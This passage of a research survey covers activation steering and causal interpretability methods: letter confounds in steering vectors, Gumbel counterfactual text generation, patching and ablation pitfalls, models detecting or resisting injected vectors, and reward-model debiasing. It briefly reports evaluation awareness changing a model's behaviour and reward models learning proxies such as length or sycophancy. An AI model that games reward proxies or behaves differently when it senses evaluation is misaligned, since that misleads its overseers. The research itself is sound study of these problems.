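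Averaging the vectors computed under each of the six letter assignments reduced the problem. With the averaged vector, Llama and Gemma followed meaning more than letters, while Mistral still slightly favoured letters. The gain in the original format fell from 4.62 to 1.26, as one would expect if most of it had come from the letters. When the model answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

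Passing a letter test doesn't guarantee that a vector will change what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama-2 models. When they swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their original effect. They then had the Llama-2 models answer open questions, and three language models rated the answers from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. The ratings agreed closely with human scores on 180 answers.

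On multiple-choice questions, the refusal vector raised the logit-style preference for the refusing option by about 3.3, but it changed the ratings of written answers by only −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice preference for the sycophantic option by 0.48 and raised the written ratings by 1.11. Only the hallucination vector increased its target behavior in both tests. The written test used twice the steering strength, so the effect sizes aren't comparable, but the greater strength makes the refusal vector's lack of effect on written answers more surprising.

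### What the same text would have been with steering

Steering can also change text unrelated to its target. Braun and colleagues cite work in which steering reduced the quality of answers to complex questions as much as halving the model's pretraining compute would have. But average quality doesn't show how steering changed a particular text. Comparing a steered sample with an unsteered one doesn't show this either, because models usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so two samples differ even without steering.

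Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by holding the randomness fixed. They use the Gumbel-max trick. Instead of converting logits into probabilities and drawing a word, one can add an independent random number to each logit and choose the word with the highest total. If the numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, every word has exactly the same probability as before. All the randomness is now in the added numbers, which a researcher can reuse.

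Here is one step for a vocabulary of two words:

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Original total | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Steered logit | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Steered total, same noise | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The original model writes the first word. With the same noise, the steered model writes the second, so steering would have changed this word.

Fixing the noise gives a different result from sampling again. Steering lowers the probability of the first word from 62.2% to 52.5%, so a fresh sample would produce the second word 47.5% of the time. With the noise fixed, steering replaces the first word in only about 16% of the cases in which the original model chose it. In these cases, the second word's noise exceeds the first's by between 0.1 and 0.5, as in the table, where the difference is 0.2.

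For an existing text, nobody knows the noise, but the text constrains it, because each chosen word must have had the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to draw plausible noise after the fact:

1. For the word that appears in the text, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(logit). In the example the shift is log(e^1.0 + e^0.5), or about 1.47.
2. For every other word, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's own logit, cut off at the winning total.
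3. Subtract each word's logit from its total to get its noise.

If the draws are 1.2 and 0.9, the noise is 0.2 and 0.4, as in the table. The researcher repeats this at every position to get noise for the whole text, then feeds that noise to the altered model. Without an intervention, the procedure reproduces the original text exactly, so any difference within the original text's length comes from the intervention. However, other noise could also have produced the original text, so another draw may give a different counterfactual text.

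### Side effects on unrelated sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B. They gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens, then generated the counterfactual continuations under several interventions. One was MEMIT, which edits the weights to change a fact, and which they used to make the model place the Louvre in Rome and koalas in New Zealand. Others were ITI for honesty, instruction tuning, and a steering method that makes activations for male biographies resemble those for female ones.

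Almost none of the Wikipedia sentences were related to these targets, so an ideal intervention would have left them nearly unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10% to 15% between the two texts. The steering methods and instruction tuning changed the text more. Instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player, and replaced a false description of conchiolins as peyote with a correct one about proteins. Some side effects were improvements, but the interventions weren't meant to change these sentences.

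Edit distance exaggerates some changes. Once the texts differ by one word, the model generates each later word from a different context. The noise is also tied to position in the text, so if one version has an extra word, the noise no longer lines up with the same phrases. A high distance may therefore reflect one early change and its many effects on the later text.

Another test used 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the fact being edited. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Some other details also changed, including the founder in one sentence, who changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. This might be an unwanted side effect, but a pope is also a more plausible founder for a museum in Rome. Deciding which changes should follow from an edit requires a causal model of the subject, which the sampling method doesn't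 provide.

### Whether the noise has a true value

Sources of noise other than the Gumbel distribution can give different counterfactuals. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an intervention changes them to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. One common way to sample is to place the words in order on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and choose the word on which a random number falls. The number 0.6 falls on the second word before the intervention and on the third word after it, although both words became more likely by the same factor. If the second word had come first on the line, the intervention would never have replaced it with another word. Researchers can't determine which order is right from the model's outputs, because every order gives the same probabilities.

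Gumbel noise avoids this arbitrary dependence on order. It has counterfactual stability, which means that a different word can replace the original only if the intervention multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the original's. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only option if the model picks the word with the highest sum of its logit and independent, identically distributed noise. That assumption comes from psychology, where Louis Thurstone used it in 1927 to describe human choices. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other methods are also stable and may give different answers.

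Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the method defines the question so that the answer must stay close to the original text. Beckers argues that if a user had typed another prompt, the possible outputs would be those the model produces for that prompt, with their ordinary probabilities, regardless of the original output. Requiring closeness helps for some purposes but hinders others, such as finding small changes to a prompt that lead to a very different answer.

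The argument concerns changes to the prompt, and Beckers leaves changes to the model for later work. A preference for closeness seems reasonable for measuring side effects, because it makes the two texts more alike than fresh samples would be, so the remaining differences are less likely to be due to chance. But the counterfactual text then depends on a modelling choice and can't be determined from the model alone. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) adjusts the recovered noise to control how closely generated student writing resembles a reference text.

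### Prompting and steering on practical tasks

Whether a steering vector's side effects matter depends on the alternatives. Cai and colleagues compared steering with writing the desired behaviour into the prompt, on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting came first, as it had on *AxBench*, which tests concepts in short answers. The newer comparison includes decisions about tools, mathematics and tasks that take several turns.

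The researchers computed vectors for the five simple instructions on which ITI had failed to single out useful heads. They used 1,014 questions to compute the vectors and steered the model on 1,014 others that didn't mention the instruction. In the tool tasks, the model had to call a suitable tool, ask for missing information, or recognise that no tool was suitable. The follow-up score also required a successful call after the user supplied the missing information. The longer tasks were 600 conversations in which the model's actions affected later steps.

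Each cell gives the percentage of successes without help, with prompting, and with the best steering method for that task and model:

| Task | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
| First decision about tools | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| Decision and follow-up | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
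| Multi-turn tool use | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |

The comparison somewhat favours steering, because each cell reports the best of five or six steering methods, chosen after the results were known. Prompting still does far better on instructions. Every steering method failed to produce the fixed ending "Hope this helps!", though steering towards lowercase often worked. A vector added throughout an answer seems poorly suited to specifying one sentence at its end.

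On Qwen, steering with a principal component of the activations gave the best first decisions about tools, scoring 42.0%, slightly above prompting. But its follow-up score was 16.3%, compared with 24.5% for prompting, so someone who measured only the first decision would have picked the wrong method. Steering did best in the multi-turn tasks, but the differences are small. On Qwen, the success rate was 10.5% against 9.5%, a difference of six conversations in 600, and on Llama the best steering method still failed in 93% of conversations.

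The gains in mathematics also didn't transfer reliably. The researchers derived the vectors from MATH500 problems and used the same settings on two competitions. On Qwen, the best method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 26.7%, but no method improved accuracy on AMC 2023. On Llama, that same method raised AMC accuracy from 25% to 35% and lowered AIME accuracy from 6.7% to 3.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME changes amount to five more correct answers on Qwen and one fewer on Llama.

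Steering could shorten reasoning, but sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. The steering that shortened Llama's reasoning most, by 22.8%, cut accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened the reasoning by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%. On Qwen, steering hardly shortened reasoning. When the models had to judge whether an agent's next action was safe, steering did slightly better than prompting on two of the three, but the best score was only 51.1%, about chance.

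These results concern vectors and heads chosen from activation statistics. Cai and colleagues didn't test heads chosen by patching or vectors trained on desired replies, so their benchmark doesn't show how well those would do on the same tasks.

### Which failures a causal choice would prevent

The letter effect on NormBank comes from confounded data, because each label always had the same letter. Choosing the vector by its effect on the output wouldn't have removed it. Gao and colleagues also steered with such a vector, the average gradient of the old letters' logit difference. At the same length as the CAA vector, it had about twice the old-letter effect (0.417 against 0.215 in probability) and pushed the answers away from the intended meaning. The outcome used to choose a vector can also be confounded. If that outcome is a higher probability of answering C, a causal method will find whatever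 raises it, including a preference for the letter itself.

Varying the letters addresses this confounder for both correlational and causal methods, but the response to a vector can still depend on the question, as Tan and colleagues found in balanced data. A causally chosen vector could have this problem too, because its average effect can be high even if it does harm on many individual questions. Even a vector that represents exactly the right concept can have side effects on other text, because later layers use that concept for several purposes or because one changed word leads to others.

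The low success rates for sycophancy in the held-out tests of Generative Causal Mediation suggest that transfer can also fail for causally chosen sites. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from function vectors, which are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. For instance, a researcher gives a model ten countries with their capitals, records the average output of each attention head, and adds up the outputs of a few heads. Adding the sum while the model processes a prompt with no examples should make it name the capital of a new country.

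The researcher chooses the heads by causal mediation. The model reads examples with randomly mismatched answers, and the researcher patches in each head's average output to measure how far it restores the correct answer. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested the method on models from many families and on 11 tasks, including translation and antonyms. With the default settings, the vectors worked well enough to reach 90% of the accuracy that five examples give for only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the number of heads and the strength raised this share to 52%. The share for task vectors, which copy a whole activation without ranking heads, was 35%, but their search covered only layers, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

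Some tasks need many attention heads, so assuming that a few are enough is part of the problem. Translation into English worked best with few heads, but translation from English needed 64 or more. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector for capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving until it included half of the model's heads.

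## When causal tests mislead

Researchers intervene on a model to check what correlations suggest, but interventions can mislead too. Patching can make a direction look important even though the model doesn't normally use it, and ablation can make an important component look irrelevant.

### A pathway that opens only under patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with patching in a toy network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then computes

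output = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals x. The signal travels through h₃. The number h₁ tracks the input just as well but has no effect on the output, while h₂ would have a strong effect but is always zero.

Let x be 1 in the source and −1 in the base. In the first two coordinates, the source is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0). They differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along (1, 1) is (1, 1). Patching along that direction therefore gives

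(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Since h₃ is still −1, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for an input of 1. Patching along (1, 1) works only because it turns a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, though the result makes it look as if the network stores x in that direction. Patching h₁ alone, h₂ alone, or both together doesn't change the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John going to a store, which breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should answer "Mary". Using distributed alignment search, they trained directions that make the model behave as if the names had come in the other order. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name (as a difference in logits) and how often it flipped the answer:

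| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the feed-forward block loses most of its effect when a part that has no effect by itself is removed. Patching the whole block slightly helps the model answer correctly. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They suggest this explains why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little.

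In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that h₃, the number that carries the signal, also fails the test. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. If the second part is removed, patching keeps only 20% of its effect.

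That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, restores the full effect. But the same is true for the misleading direction, so testing the toy network can't settle the dispute. The test is more informative in a real feed-forward block because the block writes to hundreds of dimensions.

The reply's other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, compared with the roughly 85% they had reached with Alpaca. They also point out that a large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial. For example, lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference. The change in this experiment was larger. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction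 lowers the odds to about 6 to 1.

Both sides agree that the geometry is common and that this feed-forward block contributes little or nothing to tracking the order of the names. They disagree about whether the method produced a false positive or the researchers gave too much weight to a weak result. This matters less for steering, because adding α(1, 1, 0) to the toy network's hidden numbers reliably raises the output by 2α, even though the network doesn't store x there.

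### Activations the model never produces

In the toy network, the patched state (0, 1) never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found similar divergence from natural activations with all three kinds of intervention it examined: difference-in-means vectors, SAE reconstructions and distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

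Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it. It can also make a wrong explanation look right, as in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. The network answers "A" when the sum of three neurons is positive. The researchers compute the difference in means between two A inputs and two B inputs, and add it to the B inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
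| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network answer "A" both times. But for the first B input, the steering works entirely through neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the experiment doesn't show how the network normally arrives at an "A".

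Someone who only wants the answer "A" may not mind the extra activity, unless it has consequences elsewhere. In an extended version of the network, neuron 3 and a signal from the context both contribute to a third answer, "C". The steered network still answers "A" when that signal is below 0.75, but above 0.75 it answers "C", at levels where the unsteered network wouldn't. Tests that only used contexts with a signal below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

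Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a training loss term that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. With a small weight on this term, interventions on a language model stayed as accurate as before. In a synthetic task, lower divergence also correlated with better transfer to new classes. They warn that even a smaller divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

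Steering vectors can be much larger than the differences that normally occur between a model's activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested function vectors for putting verbs into the past tense on Qwen and for translating English into Spanish on Llama. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled ones. They had little effect when shortened to that typical length. Pasting in the natural activation at the same layer and token also had little effect, perhaps because later layers still used information from the shuffled examples at other positions. The researchers chose both settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical.

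Their other experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained models to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves, then changed the state in the activations. The models applied the next move to the new state in 80% and 91% of cases on two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer. A function vector also produced the target state 64% of the time on one version, so the two interventions would have looked similar from the output alone, but no more than 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the state.

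### When other components hide a cause

Ablation can fail in the opposite way, by missing a component that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing an attention head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with the drop in that logit after the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

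The same numbers can arise without any repair. Suppose head A adds 0.5 and head B responds to A's output by subtracting 0.3, for a total of 0.2. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the total falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5, and B appears to have compensated for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. The researchers gradually varied a component's strength and found opposition that was already present in the intact model. In the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the researchers' predicted pattern behaved like B.

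Either way, ranking heads by the damage from removing them will underrate A. This may partly explain why knockouts had a low average in the head-selection experiments of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. Removing components one at a time also misses redundant ones, like the two heads that each carried the request for verse, but switching one of them on reveals its effect. To rule out a component, a researcher should therefore both remove it and switch it on.

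### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in which interpretability methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

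Causal methods can give misleading results on random networks. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour in toy networks, including random ones. Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction can match random networks to high-level models that the networks don't implement. Their result requires a very flexible nonlinear mapping between the two, so it doesn't automatically apply to linear methods such as distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in a feed-forward block with random weights, which is closer to what people do when they steer.

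The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with what the same method finds where there is nothing to find. The researcher builds B null models, for example by randomising weights or shuffling labels, and computes

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researcher should also report how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves unexplained, how the result varies with the data and random seeds, and any rival explanations that fit equally well.

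The paper applies the test only to probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing in every layer of BERT, an early language model, but they were not statistically distinguishable in any layer from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes on Pythia-160M for the locations of places passed the test in the final layers, although the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates.

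A fully random network is too easy a comparison for steering because it writes gibberish with or without a steering vector. A harder test would be to shuffle the labels of the contrast data, recompute the vector and rescale it to the original length. This leaves the trained model intact and removes only the vector's link to the concept. Even a result that beats this null model may have several explanations.

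### Whether models notice or resist a vector

An intervention is also harder to interpret if the model can detect it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models that they might inject "thoughts", then added vectors for concepts such as text in capitals. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept before the vector had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald have examined a less striking explanation, that the injected vector makes the prompt look unusual to the model.

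Whether a model reports an injection depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Training makes detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for new concepts and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. But detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of these models towards wrong answers, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often than their original versions did. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

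Some models recover from steering without such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered questions. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer. It recovered in this way in 3.8% of its responses, while four smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs.

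Self-correction under steering is partly an ordinary response to off-topic text. When the researchers pasted the off-topic text into an unsteered run, the model corrected itself more often than under steering, so it doesn't need to detect the steering vector to start again. How it then stays on topic is harder to explain. Continuations scored 8.7 without any help, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length, and 54.5 after a natural correction. Selection may account for some of the gap between the last two scores, since the researchers took the natural corrections from episodes in which the second attempt was better. Disabling 26 SAE features linked to correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling random features didn't lower it.

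The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that the range between vectors too weak to stop the model from recovering and vectors strong enough to make it incoherent will shrink as models improve, until no useful strength remains. To test this, its author tried to make Gemma 3 models misidentify a caracara, a kind of falcon, as an owl. Larger models were harder to steer, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

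This is weak evidence for a general limit. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant pathways. One commenter reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Other experiments on model size have produced conflicting results. Ali and colleagues found in 2025 that CAA was less effective in larger Llama 2 models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 as Pythia models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, though it levelled off after 2.8 billion. None of these experiments used a model near today's frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much closer, and the vector for awareness of being evaluated did change its behaviour. Steering therefore seems unlikely to stop working soon,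 but more resistance in some settings is plausible.

### The controls a causal claim needs

**Random directions of equal size** help show whether an effect depends on the direction or would come from any vector that large, but they aren't always enough. When Shih and colleagues compared vectors of equal length, Llama responded selectively to the right one, but Qwen also responded to several vectors with other kinds of structure. The models trained by Rivera and Africa mostly ignored random noise, so noise can't show whether an effect depends on the model detecting a meaningful vector. A vector for an unrelated concept, rescaled to the same length, is a better control for both problems.

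Reversing the sign of a steering vector should reverse its effect, unless the behaviour is already as rare or as common as it can be. If both signs push the behaviour the same way, as with Walsh and Barkett's wagers, the vector is more likely to be disrupting the model in general than controlling that behaviour. Part of a vector can also work against the intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) isolates the part of a CAA vector that lies along the directions where the behavioural loss curves most sharply. Steering with that part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

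Researchers should score coherence separately, because incoherent text can be mistaken for successful steering or for resistance to it. At the highest steering strength in Rivera and Africa's experiment, 55% of the original Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent. This made it look more resistant than the fine-tuned version, which kept writing fluently and gave the wrong answer.

Held-out inputs should differ from those used to find the direction, choose the layer and set the strength. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues for training some directions on a single pair of facts, since such a direction may only produce one particular answer. Testing on new examples of the same kind would reveal this. Finding a dormant side effect like the one in Grant and colleagues' network also requires new contexts, including some where the steered behaviour shouldn't matter.

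## Whether control through training data needs a causal model

Developers teach models most behaviours through training data, without editing activations. The difference between observing a variable and setting it matters here too, because a model that learns an attribute from examples also learns whatever usually accompanies it.

### Asking for praise and getting a restaurant

In attribute-conditioned generation, a developer trains a model on texts labeled with attributes such as "positive" or "negative", so that users can later request one. The model learns p(x|a), the probability of a text x given its attribute a. Its samples then resemble, in every respect, the training texts that had the requested label.

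Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of restaurant and film reviews, and 80% of the restaurant reviews but only 20% of the film reviews are positive. Out of 100 reviews, 40 are positive restaurant reviews and 10 are positive film reviews. A model that has learned p(x|positive) perfectly will therefore write about a restaurant 80% of the time when a user asks only for a positive review. Setting the sentiment by intervention would leave the share of restaurant reviews at 50%.

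If z is the category of the review, the two distributions are

p(x|a) = Σ p(x|a, z) p(z|a)

p(x|do(a)) = Σ p(x|a, z) p(z)

where both sums run over the categories. The second formula is known as backdoor adjustment. It uses the overall share of each category instead of its share among positive reviews. A developer can get the same result by giving each training example the weight p(a)/p(a|z). Positive restaurant reviews get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and positive film reviews 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the 40 and the 10 both count as 25.

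The adjustment takes very little work, but it requires a category label for every review, and z has to include every common cause of sentiment and text. There must also be some positive film reviews to learn from. The causal graph has to be right too. If z were the number of exclamation marks, which enthusiasm probably increases, the adjustment would give positive reviews as few exclamation marks as the average review, which would remove part of what makes them sound positive.

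Whether to adjust also depends on the purpose. Someone simulating a realistic stream of positive reviews wants 80% restaurants.

### Early causal models of text generation

*A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (Hu and Li, 2022) addresses the common case in which few examples have a category label. It treats the confounder as a hidden vector z, which a network infers from the text, the attribute and, where available, the label. To write a new text, the model draws z independently of the attribute. To rewrite an existing text, it infers z from that text, changes the attribute and generates again. These are the three steps of Pearl's counterfactual procedure, with z held fixed, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues hold the sampling noise fixed.

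They tested the method on reviews from Yelp, selected so that sentiment and category agreed in 90% of cases, and on short biographies in which gender and occupation group agreed in 95%. Only 10,000 of the 510,000 training reviews had a category label. In the table, "control" is how often the text has the requested attribute, and "match" is how often its category or occupation group agrees with that attribute, with 50% meaning no correlation:

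| Model | Yelp: control | Yelp: match | Biographies: control | Biographies: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 79.1% | 78.7% | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| Causal model without confounder losses | 91.1% | 89.2% | 97.3% | 70.1% |
| Full causal model | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.2% | 62.4% |

The second row leaves out the training losses that keep z the same when the attribute changes. On Yelp, this version followed the requested sentiment well but was more biased than the ordinary model, so drawing a causal graph wasn't enough to remove the correlation. The full model reduced the correlation but didn't eliminate it, and its biographies were less fluent, with a perplexity of 32.0 against 17.0 (lower is better).

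Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, worked with single words instead. Filters for toxic language often penalise the names of social groups, because those names occur in many toxic sentences. To separate a word's own contribution from that of its usual company, they replaced it with likely alternatives and measured the change in a classifier's toxicity score f:

effect(t) = average over sentences s containing t of [f(s) − average f(s′)]

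where s′ is s with t replaced. In their example, a sentence calling a gender group stupid scores 0.92. Replacing the name of the group lowers the average score only to 0.88, so the name gets an effect of 0.04. Replacing "stupid" lowers it to 0.05, so that word gets 0.87. They stored these effects in a table, scored whole sentences by the largest effect or by the sum, and fine-tuned a language model to avoid high scores. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, developed the argument that such effects protect social groups better than co-occurrence does.

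The method measures a word's effect on the classifier, so if the classifier penalises a group's name, the measured effect will include that penalty. The word "women" still got 0.11 for hatefulness. The rule for combining words is also a crude causal graph. "Nobody here is stupid" would score at least 0.87 under the rule that takes the largest effect, because the table doesn't account for negation.

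Later work has applied causal models to other parts of the problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) uses a causal model of how training questions arise to stop a language model from tying its reasoning to particular names and events. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use steering with SAE features to produce texts meant to differ in only one respect, so that they can measure its effect on readers. They found that simple comparisons were still substantially biased because the steered texts also differed in other ways, and they corrected for this statistically.

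### Reward models and the reasons behind a preference

Most of this work now concerns preference training. People, or other models, compare two responses to a prompt. A reward model r learns to predict their choices, usually with

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

and the developer trains the language model to write responses with a high reward. If the preferred responses tend to be longer or to agree with the user, the reward model can learn length or agreement as a proxy for quality, and the language model will then produce more of it.

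*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) draws a causal graph in which length influences people's choices separately from quality, and trains the reward to be statistically independent of length. The goal is that changing only the length of a response shouldn't change its reward, and the paper acknowledges that independence is necessary but not sufficient for this. A reward model that favours long answers to half of the prompts and short answers to the other half could give rewards that are independent of length overall, even though they depend on length for every prompt.

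*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it re-examined a published correction for length. On one benchmark, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was larger in magnitude than before.

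The direct way to teach a reward model what matters is to show it pairs of answers that differ in one respect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve or worsen one relevant attribute of an answer, such as its accuracy. Because these edits often change the style as well, it adds pairs of answers written for a different question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is useful, so the reward model learns not to reward bullet points on their own. *RATE* (2024) deals with the same problem when measuring how an attribute affects the reward. Suppose a gloomy answer gets a reward of 2.0, a cheerful rewrite gets 3.0, and rewriting that as gloomy again gets 2.4. Cheerfulness appears to add 1.0, but the second rewrite would have got 2.0 if only the tone had changed. If the extra 0.4 comes from grammar that the first rewrite fixed, comparing the two rewrites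 gives a better estimate, 0.6.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) first identified six likely biases in one reward model from 50 pairs of responses. It then created training pairs by adding a biasing feature to the rejected response while keeping its substance. Training on these pairs reduced several kinds of bias, most clearly in two of the three reward models tested. But the added feature may then appear mostly in rejected responses, so the reward model could learn to penalize it instead of ignoring it.

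*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't. In a test similar to the restaurant example, the researchers put a sycophantic phrase in front of 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. The reward model with the split was less sensitive to spurious features than the baselines. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts this literature into methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes and methods that strengthen the influence of relevant ones.

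All these methods depend on knowing, or guessing, which attributes are spurious. Some confounders lie outside the text. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users have different objectives, which developers usually can't observe. If people who want brief answers mostly ask about code, a reward model may learn to score brief answers about code higher. The paper recommends deliberately varying such factors when collecting preferences, because changing the reward model afterwards can only partly fix the problem.

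### A causal formula with correlational neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change a reward model's activations without retraining it. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the question, exclamation marks or bold text, and fix each one at its median m*. The comparison between two responses becomes

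r(y₁; do(m := m*)) − r(y₂; do(m := m*))

which is a controlled direct effect, the effect of the response when the mediators can't vary. The formula is causal, but the choice of neurons is correlational.

The table gives the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, on a standard benchmark, including the pairs in which the better response is longer and those in which it is shorter:

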